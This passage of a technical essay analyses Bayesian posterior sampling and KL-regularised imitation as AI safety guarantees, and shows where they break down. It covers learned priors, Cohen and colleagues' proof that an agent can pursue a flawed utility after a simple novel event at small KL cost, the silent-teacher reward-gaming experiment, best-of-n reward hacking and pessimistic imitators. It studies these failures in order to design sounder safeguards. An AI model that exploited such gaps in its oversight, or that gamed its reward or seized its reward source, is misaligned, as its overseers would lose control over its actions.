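They illustrate the method with a test of whether a coin is fair. Half of the prior is on a fair coin, and the other half is spread evenly over all possible biases. They want to ignore errors that shift the share of heads by about 0.02, so they set $\alpha = 1/(2 \times 0.02^2) = 1{,}250$. Suppose recording errors make a fair coin appear to land heads 51% of the time. After 100,000 tosses at that rate, the ordinary posterior gives the fair coin a probability of less than one in a million, while the coarsened posterior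 gives it about 96%. If the share is 56%, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior also rejects the fair coin once there are enough tosses.

The following table applies three rules to the temperature log, and gives the harmful theory's probability when it gains exactly 0.05 nats per reading.

| Readings | Ordinary posterior | Tempered, $\beta = 0.1$ | Coarsened, $\alpha = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
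| 100 | 148 in a million | 1.6 in a million | 12 in a million |
| 277 | 51% | 4 in a million | 39 in a million |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 148 in a million | 94 in a million |
| 2,763 | nearly 100% | 50% | 125 in a million |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 141 in a million |

The coarsened posterior never gives the harmful theory a probability above about 148 in a million, because the data never count as more than 100 readings. But this bound depends heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1{,}250$, as in the coin example, the harmful theory would overtake after about 355 readings, not much later than under the ordinary posterior.

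One could set $\alpha$ from an estimate of how wrong the harmless theory A is. If $\alpha$ is at most $1/D(p^*\|A)$, a rival can gain at most $\alpha\,D(p^*\|A) \le 1$ nat on A by being nearer to the truth, since $D$ is never negative. Its odds then rise by a factor of at most $e$, apart from luck. For the thermometer, $\alpha$ is about 17, so a log of any length counts as no more than about 17 readings. Data can still rule out a much worse theory. One that is ten times as far from the truth as A would lose about 9 nats relative to A, which is odds of roughly 8,000 to 1 against it. But the owner has to know how wrong her best harmless theory is, and if she knew that, she could probably correct it.

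Miller and Dunson's own experiments suggest that the method can work with a rough choice of $\alpha$. In one, they estimated how many past values influence the next value in a time series. The correct answer was four, but the noise varied over time in a way that none of the models allowed for. With 10,000 observations, any $\alpha$ between 100 and 1,200 put most of the posterior on four, while the standard method favoured much larger numbers when the sample was large.

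In another example, the outcome depended on a slightly curved function of one input, but the models allowed only straight lines. The standard posterior used more and more irrelevant inputs as the data grew to 50,000 points. The coarsened posterior with $\alpha = 50$ continued to favour the right number of terms but was considerably more uncertain than necessary about one weight. They set $\alpha$ using knowledge of the true curve, which they admit was cheating.

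### Replacing the likelihood altogether

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, let the user choose what counts as a good fit. Their general Bayesian update replaces the negative log-likelihood with a loss $\ell(h, D)$:

$$P(h) \propto \pi(h)\,e^{-w\,\ell(h,D)},$$

where $w$ is again a learning rate. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and $w = 1$, this is Bayes' rule. Like Bayes' rule, it gives the same answer whether the data arrive together or in parts. The distribution minimizes expected loss, multiplied by $w$, plus KL divergence from the prior, so it has the same form as the optimization problem behind the ordinary posterior.

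A suitable loss can remove a modelling error whose effect tempering only slows. If the greenhouse owner scores theories by squared error, the thermometer's noise level no longer matters. Theory A predicts the average correctly and theory B is off by 0.16 degrees, so A gains about $0.026w$ per reading and B never overtakes it. A loss that counts wrong classifications adds one point for each mistake, so one typing error can't multiply the odds by ten million. The total loss also lies between 0 and $n$, which caps $1/q^*$ at $e^{wn}$.

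The choice of $w$ is then harder to justify than for a likelihood. Jewson points out that probabilities have a natural scale because they must add up to one, but nothing fixes the scale of a loss. Measuring temperature in tenths of a degree instead of degrees multiplies every squared error by 100. This doesn't change which theory fits best, but with the same $w$ the sampler draws that theory far more often.

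The new loss also measures only what the owner chose to measure. If B had the correct average and A were off by 0.16 degrees, squared error would favour B just as steadily, and the log would still contain no reading taken without the cut-out switch.

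## How a learned prior breaks the guarantee

Nobody can write down a prior over every theory a scientist might consider, but a language model trained on scientific writing assigns a probability to every text, including every written theory. Using that distribution as the prior is convenient, but it makes the cost bound relative to the model's distribution over theories instead of the scientists'.

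Write $T$ for the trusted distribution, meaning the theories that careful scientists would propose, and from here on write $B$ for the learned prior instead of a harmful set. The posterior is $B(h)L(h)/Z$, where $Z$ now averages the likelihood over $B$, and the bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{post}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q^*}\,\mathbb{E}_B[c].$$

A designer who trusts the scientists has some idea of $\mathbb{E}_T[c]$, but the bound needs $\mathbb{E}_B[c]$. Density ratios multiply, so she can connect the two if she can find a number $M$ with $B(h) \le M\,T(h)$ for every hypothesis:

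$$\frac{P(h\mid D)}{T(h)} = \frac{P(h\mid D)}{B(h)}\cdot\frac{B(h)}{T(h)} \le \frac{M}{q^*}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{post}}[c] \le \frac{M}{q^*}\,\mathbb{E}_T[c].$$

Max-divergences are logarithms of probability ratios, so they add along the chain while the ratios multiply. If the learned prior never more than doubles a trusted probability, the factor of 83.5 from the example with a thousand hypotheses becomes 167, which is a small loss. But ordinary training doesn't provide a bound $M$ on how many times larger than the trusted probability the learned one can be.

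### What maximum likelihood leaves unchecked

Language models learn mostly by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting $B$ until it gives high probability to samples from $T$. With unlimited data, this is the same as minimizing

$$\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,B) = \sum_h T(h)\ln\frac{T(h)}{B(h)}.$$

The weights in this sum are the trusted probabilities, so $B$ gets a large penalty for giving too little probability to something scientists often propose, but almost no penalty for giving too much to something they never propose. The sum penalizes the second error only indirectly, because giving probability to bad theories leaves less for good ones.

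Suppose $T$ gives harmful hypotheses a total probability of $10^{-12}$, $B$ gives them $10^{-3}$, and the two agree on the relative probabilities of everything else. Then $\mathrm{KL}(T\|B)$ is about 0.001 nats, which looks like an excellent fit, but the harmful hypotheses are a billion times more probable under $B$. If the data favour them by the full factor of 83.5, their posterior probability is about 8%. With $T$ as the prior, the same factor would give them a posterior probability of less than one in ten billion.

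More training data helps only slowly. If none of $n$ training examples is harmful, a model that gives harmful hypotheses a share of $1/n$ loses only about one nat of log-likelihood over the whole data set compared with a model that gives them nothing. Pushing the share below $1/n$ therefore barely improves the fit. With a billion examples, the share could still be one in a billion, which is a thousand times the trusted figure. A network may well do better by generalising from what the examples have in common, but we can't tell from its fit to the data whether it has.

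If $T$ excludes a set of hypotheses, a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ does limit the probability $B$ can give that set, to at most $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$. For small $\varepsilon$ this is about $\varepsilon$, so the set's posterior share is at most about $\varepsilon/q^*$. But KL divergence adds up over the words of a text. If a model is off by 0.01 nats per word, it is off by 10 nats over a theory of a thousand words, and the limit then allows $B$ to give up to 99.995% of its probability to texts that no scientist would write.

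Reversing the divergence does not fully solve the problem, because a KL divergence in either direction is an average and therefore a poor substitute for a cap on the ratio. $\mathrm{KL}(B\|T)$ is infinite if $B$ allows anything that $T$ rules out completely, but it is only 0.02 nats in the example.

A Bayesian imitator, which averages over many models of the demonstrator, has the same one-sided protection. If the true demonstrator $T$ is among the models and has prior weight $w$, the average $B$ satisfies $B \ge wT$ everywhere. This caps $T/B$ at $1/w$, but the chain requires a cap on $B/T$.

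### An imitator that leaves room for the optimizer

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study this problem for reinforcement learning agents in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Developers commonly train such an agent to earn reward while limiting its KL divergence from a base policy that models human behaviour. They hope that an agent close to the base policy will also be close to the humans it models.

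The first result is that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, an imitator presses it once in two thousand times, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. The divergence from the person to the imitator is 0.0005 nats and the divergence from the agent to the imitator is zero, but the divergence from the agent to the person is infinite.

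The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, so its prior weight on a program halves with each extra bit of the program's length. Trusted humans choose the first actions, and the imitator predicts what they would do next. An agent then maximizes a utility function $U$ that its designers got slightly wrong. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal utility is dangerous, for example because an agent can most reliably keep its reward high by seizing control of whatever issues the reward.

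Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before, and let $K(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program for $x$. Once $E$ happens, for any value $v$ below the best achievable, there is a policy worth more than $v$ whose KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of its life is at most

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d \ \text{ bits},$$

where $\xi$ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far and $d$ is a small constant.

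To prove this, take any program in the imitator's mixture and build a copy that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then pursues $U$. The copy needs at most $\Delta$ extra bits to describe $E$ and $U$ and to encode the search, so its prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. The two programs make the same predictions before $E$, so no amount of human data changes the odds between them. Summed over all programs, the copies hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's weight, so an agent that switches to pursuing $U$ when $E$ happens diverges from the imitator by at most $\Delta$ bits. The copies resemble the programs in the malign-prior argument, but they need only a short description of when to switch, not a simulated civilisation.

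Neither the trusted humans' actual conduct nor the amount of training data appears in $\Delta$. More data only reduces the number of simple events that have not yet occurred, and it does so extremely slowly. For example, reaching step one trillion is a new event with a very short description, and an agent can imitate the humans until then without using any of its KL budget. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

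Replacing the KL penalty with a quantilizer's cap doesn't remove the problem if the base is this imitator. The proof shows that the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times its probability under the dangerous policy. This caps the density ratio itself, not just its average logarithm, so an agent that maximized utility under a ratio cap of $2^{\Delta}$ could do equally well.

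### The silent teacher

Solomonoff induction can't run on any computer, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, to play a student in a written conversation. A second system played the teacher. After each student reply, it earned a reward between 0 and 1 equal to the reply's positive sentiment score. Mixtral was also the teacher's base policy.

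The usual fixed penalty per word proved hard to tune, so they designed a network that takes a total KL budget for the conversation as an input and stays within it. They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat teachers because it earned too little reward.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. An empty message tends to bring an empty reply, which the sentiment model scores as neutral (0.5), and empty messages are so short that many fit into one conversation. The teacher used most of its budget early on to establish this pattern. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more empty messages, so continuing used very little of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it pursued the same pattern with moderate success.

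GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The figures give the share of comparisons that each side won.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

Doubling the conversation's length while keeping the total budget fixed halves the allowed divergence per word. Even so, the teacher sent empty messages about as often with a budget of 10 nats and more often with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. A developer who monitors only the divergence per word would miss this.

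Cohen and colleagues had no way to measure how far the silent teacher was from real human teachers, so the distance is a matter of judgement. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the silent teacher is further from the human teachers than from the model of them.

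The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows a reward-seeking system steering a learned base towards a simple behaviour, silence, with little KL divergence from it. But silence is simple whether or not it maximizes reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether reward-maximizing behaviour is generally simple. The teacher's silence was also rude, far from catastrophic.

### From reward-seeking agents to posterior samplers

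A posterior sampler doesn't search for reward, so only some of this applies to it, but the part about the imitator applies in full. A Bayesian learner with a broad prior keeps some probability on simple behaviours that the demonstrator would never show, and any rule that uses the learner as its base distribution starts from that probability.

The amplification doesn't carry over automatically. The switching programs fit the past as well as the programs they copy, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged. A sampler with a correct likelihood would draw them at about their original rate, which is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ and possibly no higher. To become common, they would have to fit some later data better than competing programs do.

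The difference nearly disappears when the likelihood is an exponentiated reward. As Korbak and colleagues pointed out, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ is then a posterior with the base as its prior. A KL budget gives the same form if the environment is deterministic, with $\beta$ low enough that the policy uses the whole budget. In the Mixtral experiment, the student's replies were close to deterministic, so the silent teacher came close to being an approximate posterior sampler whose prior was a language model and whose log-likelihood was a multiple of the total sentiment score. Training the teacher to match its target more closely would not have made it more polite.

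### Staying below the demonstrator

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It starts from the same set of plausible models as the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, in which a smaller $\alpha$ admits less probable models. But instead of averaging the models, the imitator gives each option the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it:

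$$B_\alpha(h) = \min_{i\,\in\,\text{plausible set}} B_i(h).$$

Two equally weighted, plausible models might assign the harmful hypotheses probabilities of 0.2% and one in a trillion. Averaging them gives about 0.1%, while taking the minimum gives at most one in a trillion.

When the true demonstrator $T$ is in the plausible set, the minimum can't exceed $T$, so $B_\alpha(h) \le T(h)$ everywhere. This is the missing bound in the chain, with $M = 1$. Any limit on the density ratio or KL divergence relative to $B_\alpha$ therefore also holds relative to $T$. As with the guardrail, $T$ very probably stays in the set if $\alpha$ is far below $T$'s prior weight $w$.

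The minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one because the models disagree. The imitator uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator what to do. A posterior sampler could instead multiply $B_\alpha$ by the likelihood and normalise. With $Z_\alpha = \sum_h B_\alpha(h)L(h)$, the result satisfies

$$P(h) = \frac{B_\alpha(h)\,L(h)}{Z_\alpha} \le \frac{L_{\max}}{Z_\alpha}\,T(h),$$

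so its expected cost is at most $L_{\max}/Z_\alpha$ times that of the trusted distribution. The designer could calculate this factor without knowing $T$. If the plausible models all give the well-fitting hypotheses at least half their trusted probability, caution costs at most about a factor of two. If the models disagree sharply about those hypotheses, $Z_\alpha$ is tiny and the bound is useless, which at least tells her to ask for help.

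Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested their imitator on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly depart from their tastes. The imitator chose among about half a million models of the agent, with $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. No client quit in twenty runs of 32,768 steps each. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, or on about 4% of the roughly 12,000 steps that required a recommendation.

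Their theorem promises much less than this. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \theta_t^3 \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

The sum is finite, so requests for help must become rarer. But if the half-million models start with equal weights, the bound for the toy problem is about $10^{50}$. Actual performance was far better than the theorem implies.

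Asking for help slightly loosens the safety guarantee that holds when the imitator acts by itself. The demonstrator chooses the action in a fraction $\theta_t$ of cases, which adds to the imitator's own share, so an action's total probability can reach $1+\theta_t$ times the demonstrator's. These factors multiply over time. With $\theta_t$ at 1% for a thousand steps, the product is about 21,000. The general theorem shows that sufficiently improbable events under the demonstrator remain improbable, but the bound falls only with the cube of a logarithm. Squaring the demonstrator's probability, from one in a million to one in a trillion, lowers the bound by at most a factor of eight.

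The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be one of the models, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider infeasible in many settings. They also have no general method for estimating $w$, on which the choice of $\alpha$ depends. According to the later paper, nobody yet knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator with a reasonable amount of computation. An ensemble of networks might be a start, but where catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. The method may also make the agent less capable, because an agent that must stay close to human behaviour can't fully exploit superhuman skill.

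*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model pessimistic instead of the imitator. It reports that agents with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. Agents with the pessimistic reward model did better without the penalty, and performed well despite diverging far from the base. This is encouraging evidence that pessimism reduces common exploitation of reward errors, but it doesn't test harms too rare to show up in the evaluation.

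Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, offer a theoretical alternative. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their Bayesian agent also considers a large negative reward possible. After a long run of good rewards, it avoids novel schemes that might plausibly bring the negative one, and it hands control to a safe mentor whenever its predicted value drops below a threshold. They prove that the optimizing part of the agent never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has done so. This addresses the simple unprecedented events that the earlier theorem relied on, but it requires the mentors to be safe.

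### Using the same data twice

A learned prior may already reflect the data the sampler will use. For example, a language model that supplies a prior over explanations of an experiment may have trained on its published results. In the simplest case, the learned prior is the posterior from a first pass through the data, $B(h) \propto \pi(h)L(h)$. The sampler then multiplies by $L(h)$ again, so it draws in proportion to $\pi(h)L(h)^2$.

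The greenhouse owner would do the same by writing down each pair of failures twice, which raised the probability of the timer from 10% to 36%. The cost factor for the second pass alone is reassuringly small. The evidence under the learned prior is $0.54\times0.06 + 0.36\times0.40 + 0.10\times1 \approx 0.276$, so the factor is about 3.6, compared with 10 for the first pass. But the factor relative to the owner's original prior is the product of the two, about 36.

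In the extreme case, a prior that has memorised the data puts all its probability on the best-fitting hypothesis. The factor is exactly 1, because every draw from the prior is already the timer, at a cost of 100. A low factor is reassuring only if the prior is independent of the data or the designer has checked the prior's expected cost.

Reusing the data also invalidates the result that the average cost of posterior sampling is no higher than the prior's, because that argument averages over data while holding the prior fixed. If the prior can depend on the outcome of a hundred coin tosses, it can favour whichever Sure Thing hypothesis matches that outcome.

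Statisticians encounter the same issue in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the prediction error of a hypothesis drawn at random. A typical result concerns a loss between 0 and 1 and a sample of $m$ independent observations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every distribution $P$ over hypotheses, the average loss on new data exceeds the average loss on the sample by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(2\sqrt{m}/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

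The posterior $P$ may depend on the sample in any way, but the prior $\pi$ may not depend on it at all. As *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) explains, a prior that resembles the posterior makes the KL term small, but the theorem requires choosing the prior before drawing the sample.

The designer can satisfy this condition by fitting the prior to one part of the data and updating on the other. For an exact Bayesian with independent data, this split loses no information, since each observation still counts once.

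*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) surveys other options. One is to fix a list of candidate priors in advance, prove the bound for all of them at once, and use the data to choose among them. With a million candidates and an equal share of $\delta$ for each, this adds $\ln 10^6$, or about 14 nats, to the numerator.

Another option, from *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018), is to learn the prior from the same sample with a differentially private procedure. Differential privacy means that changing one observation changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. The prior then depends so little on any single observation that it behaves almost as if it depended only on the data distribution. The remaining dependence on the sample makes the bound somewhat larger, but a better-matched prior can offset the increase by shrinking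 the KL term.

Differential privacy is a ratio cap, so it fits into the chain. Replacing the $m$ observations one at a time with those of a fixed reference data set changes the learned prior's probability for any hypothesis, averaged over the procedure's own randomness, by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon m}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 10,000 observations, that factor is about 22,000. The cap limits how much the data can change the prior, but someone still has to show that the prior learned from the reference data is safe.

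PAC-Bayes bounds can't provide that evidence because they cover a loss that the designer can measure on the sample, but the cost $c(h)$ in Taylor's constraint is unknown to the sampler. A prior can satisfy every PAC-Bayes condition and still assign harmful hypotheses a billion times their probability under the trusted distribution.

### Learning a prior from earlier tasks

Simchowitz and colleagues developed their bound on Thompson sampling with a wrong prior for settings where the prior is learned. The bound grows with the square of the number of steps. Their agent faces many related tasks, estimates from the early ones how tasks vary, and uses that estimate as its prior in later tasks.

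The key lemma compares the posteriors produced by two priors. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between the priors, meaning the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. If the data come from the first prior and the likelihood is right, the average distance between the two posteriors is at most $2\varepsilon$. The bound grows with $H^2$ because the agent's choice at each of $H$ steps differs from the right one with probability at most about $2\varepsilon$, and each wrong choice can lose up to $H$ steps' worth of reward.

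In the earlier example, the distance between $T$ and $B$ was 0.001. By the lemma, if $T$ describes how often each hypothesis is true, the harmful hypotheses' posterior probability is at most about 0.2% on average. By Markov's inequality, data that produce the 8% can occur at most about 2.4% of the time. But the bound is additive, so it allows an average of 0.2% whether the trusted probability was one in a million or one in a trillion. Making the demonstrators safer therefore doesn't tighten it.

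Reducing $\varepsilon$ takes many tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a number of tasks proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ is enough when actions are independent and their success rates are drawn from beta distributions, a standard family on the range from 0 to 1. For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, this bound is a multiple of ten thousand tasks, which is feasible for a website with many visitors, but for an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-12}$ it is a multiple of $10^{24}$.

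Performance also depends on which features of the prior the agent learns. In a simulation with six actions whose rewards were correlated in two groups of three, an agent that learned both the average rewards and the correlations eventually performed nearly as well as one with the correct prior. The performance of an agent that learned only the averages levelled off well below that.

Total variation is an even worse safeguard than KL divergence when the selector seeks reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent maximizes utility within a fixed total variation distance of its base, it raises the probability only of actions that are optimal under its flawed utility function. This holds even if the base is the trusted policy. Moving 1% of the probability to an action adds the same total variation distance whether that action was common under the base or impossible.

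### Do language models update by Bayes' rule?

So far the learned prior has been wrong but the updating exact. When a language model also does the updating, by reading the data and stating its conclusions, the factor $L(h)/Z$ applies only if the model follows Bayes' rule.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests one consequence of the rule. Suppose a model sees fifty coin tosses and predicts the next one. Then suppose that, before predicting, it generates some further tosses and reads them as data. The invented tosses contain no information about the coin, so a Bayesian's prediction may change in any one run but must stay the same on average. This is the martingale property that kept the average posterior cost at the prior's level. If a model's beliefs drift as it reads its own output, the probability it assigns to a harmful hypothesis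 can rise on average without any evidence.

They tested versions of Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against a reference Bayesian model. With 50 observed coin tosses and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent with 100 generated tosses. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated in a simulated medical task written in words. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would as data accumulated.

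Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, is not Bayesian. They relied mainly on short sequences because small errors at each step accumulate over long ones. Their data were synthetic, and all of the models date from 2023 or earlier.

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) disputes the all-or-nothing reading. Language models often change their predictions when the same examples are reordered, which an exact Bayesian with exchangeable data would never do. The paper measures the resulting loss in predictive accuracy and finds that the models' predictions are still closer to the Bayesian answer than to a simple maximum-likelihood fit, especially with few examples. This is a sensible standard for prediction, but the loss is a cumulative KL divergence, so a small value doesn't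 cap how far the model can inflate a rare hypothesis.

Findings on stated beliefs are similarly mixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) finds that larger and more capable pre-trained models update more consistently with Bayes' theorem. *Martingale Score* (2025) finds that a model's earlier opinion predicts which way its belief will move during extended reasoning, so some of the movement can't be a response to evidence. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the Bayesian posteriors in a simulated trial, and deviations remained even when the prompt told the models to use Bayes' rule. The large models could also accurately imitate several biased updating rules when the prompt supplied the formula.

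The most recent of these studies, *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), compares the posteriors that GPT-4o and Claude report with those implied by their stated priors and likelihoods. The two roughly agree, but the deviations are statistically significant. In another experiment, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite, because the models assigned the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. Bayes' rule then makes the other hypothesis certain, however improbable it was beforehand. With such numbers, a prior of one in a trillion on a harmful hypothesis would offer no protection, even if the model applied the rule perfectly.

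## Repeated draws, selection among samples and inexact samplers

The factor $1/q^*$ applies to one hypothesis drawn exactly from the posterior. A working system makes many draws, may keep only the best-scoring one, and usually relies on a trained network that approximates the posterior.

### Many draws

Suppose a system makes $m$ independent draws and the total harm is the sum of the harms from each. Expected total harm is then $m$ times that of a single draw under both the posterior and the prior, so the ratio of posterior to prior harm is still at most $1/q^*$, but the total grows with $m$. In the example with a thousand hypotheses, where the factor is 83.5, a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance per prior draw has at most about a one-in-twelve-million chance per posterior draw. Over a million posterior draws, the chance of at least one disaster is at most about 8%.

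Harm can also depend on the combination of draws. The probability of a list of hypotheses is the product of their individual probabilities, so the density ratios multiply and the factor can reach $(1/q^*)^m$ for $m$ draws. If harm occurs only when the greenhouse owner draws the timer twice in a row, its chance is $0.01^2$ under the prior and $0.1^2$ under the posterior, a factor of 100 instead of the 10 for a single draw.

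This can happen even when the prior and likelihood are correct. One posterior draw then has no higher expected cost, averaged over the data, than one prior draw, but two posterior draws tend to agree because they depend on the same data. The owner expects matching failures 10% of the time, so her average chance of drawing the timer twice is 0.1%, ten times the chance under two independent prior draws. If she watches for enough nights to identify the cause, the chance rises to 1%, a hundred times that under the prior.

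Jessica Taylor identified the same problem for quantilizers. In her example, a player names a number between 0 and 1 in each of two games and gains that much utility, and the base distribution is uniform. A quantilizer with $q = 1/8$ that treats the games separately always picks both numbers from the top eighth of the range. If only such pairs are harmful, the base distribution causes harm one time in 64 and the quantilizer causes it every time, so the probability of harm rises by a factor of 64. A quantilizer that treats the pair as a single choice picks from the eighth of all pairs with the highest sums. It picks a harmful pair one time in eight, so the factor is 8, which matches the bound of $1/q$.

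Assuming that harms add up across actions can hide a disaster caused by the whole sequence. Taylor imagines a stock-trading AI that buys or sells one share every minute. The base distribution makes each choice half the time. Another computer records the trades as bits and, after a million of them, runs the file as a program. The AI's trades spell out the source code of a dangerous AI. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under the base, so if harms added up across trades, the system would be at most twice as harmful as the base. But the whole sequence has probability $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ under the base and 1 under the AI. Taylor notes that quantilizing each trade independently wouldn't produce this outcome. Independent posterior draws wouldn't either, unless someone who controls the data arranges for the evidence to favour the next trade in that sequence every minute.

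A large factor does not always mean a large risk, because harms that need several bad draws are rare under the prior. Suppose a system takes a majority vote among five draws in the thousand-hypothesis example, where the harmful hypothesis is one of the ten that fit well. The chance that the harmful hypothesis gets at least three votes rises from one in a hundred million under the prior to 0.5% under the posterior. That is a factor of about 500,000, but the risk is still lower than the 8.3% chance that a single posterior draw is harmful. Conversely, if the greenhouse owner draws one hypothesis and uses it twice instead of drawing twice, the factor for two timers in a row falls from 100 to 10, but their chance under the posterior rises from 1% to 10%.

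### Keeping the best of several draws

A system that keeps the highest-scoring of $m$ draws can't keep a hypothesis it never drew. Since $h$ appears among $m$ posterior draws with probability at most $m\,P(h \mid D)$,

$$P_{\text{best of } m}(h) \;\le\; m\,P(h \mid D) \;\le\; \frac{m}{q^*}\,\pi(h).$$

The factor can therefore reach $m/q^*$, and the rule approaches maximization as $m$ grows. If the harmful hypothesis scores slightly above the other nine that fit well, the system picks it whenever it appears among the samples.

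| Posterior draws | Chance of picking the harmful hypothesis | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 83 |
| 5 | 35% | 353 |
| 10 | 58% | 582 |
| 50 | 98.7% | 987 |

If it scores slightly below the other nine, best-of-50 almost never picks it. A designer who doesn't know which is the case has replaced a steady 8.3% chance of harm with an unknown chance that depends on small differences in the score.

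*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that as selection gets stronger, the true reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Trials with few draws may not reveal which pattern applies. In one example from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the highest-scoring output has a probability of one in 100,000, so a thousand draws have a 1% chance of including it. As the number of draws increases, the KL divergence from the original distribution levels off and then climbs again when the next rare output starts to appear.

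One remedy is to penalize candidates that were unlikely to begin with. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that reward hacking remains a valid concern when the number of candidates is large. It proposes a penalty based on the total probability by which a rule $P$ exceeds $M$ times its base $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{E}_M = \sum_x \max\{0,\; P(x) - M\gamma(x)\}.$$

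This suits rare harms because any harmful set $B$ satisfies $P(B) \le M\gamma(B) + \mathcal{E}_M$. The earlier fix for unbounded likelihoods had the same form.

A sampler can also choose among the candidates at random, favouring those with higher scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies such a rule, with a temperature $\lambda$ that controls how strongly the score counts. As $\lambda$ falls to zero, the rule becomes best-of-$n$. As $n$ grows with $\lambda$ fixed, the output distribution approaches the base distribution reweighted by $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$, and the KL divergence between the two shrinks like $1/n$.

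If the base is the prior, the score is the log-likelihood and $\lambda = 1$, that limit is the posterior. A designer can cap the factor simply by limiting $n$. A hypothesis has to appear among the $n$ prior draws to be chosen, so its probability can't exceed $n\,\pi(h)$, whatever the data are. For ten coins with a hundred tosses each, using a thousand prior draws would reduce the cap from a billion to a thousand. But the chosen hypothesis would usually fit the data much worse than a posterior draw.

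### Generators that refine their theories

A theory generator may sample several theories, rank them, keep the best and write variants of it for the next round. Each round of $m$ candidates can multiply the factor by $m$, so $k$ rounds allow a factor of up to $m^k/q^*$. Ten rounds of ten theories allow a factor of up to $10^{10}/q^*$, while picking the best of a hundred posterior draws allows only $100/q^*$, even though both methods score a hundred theories.

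Even this limit depends on how the variants are written. If the writing process would leave the prior unchanged when applied to prior draws, it preserves any cap of the form $P(h) \le M\pi(h)$, and only the ranking raises the factor $M$. A language model that rewrites theories to improve them will not generally have this property. It could turn a harmless draft into a theory with almost no prior probability, and then no bound relative to the prior holds.

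GFlowNets, which are trained to sample objects in proportion to a reward, were designed for this kind of loop. In Bengio and colleagues' work on molecule design, a laboratory tests each batch of molecules, and the network that scores them is then retrained on the results. The tests correct errors in the score only for properties that the laboratory measures, so a harmful property it doesn't measure can persist through every round.

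### What a small sampling error can cost

Suppose costs lie between 0 and $c_{\max}$, and a trained sampler $S$ is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the posterior. At worst, the error moves a probability of $\varepsilon$ from harmless hypotheses to the most harmful one, so

$$\mathbb{E}_S[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q^*}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] + \varepsilon\,c_{\max}.$$

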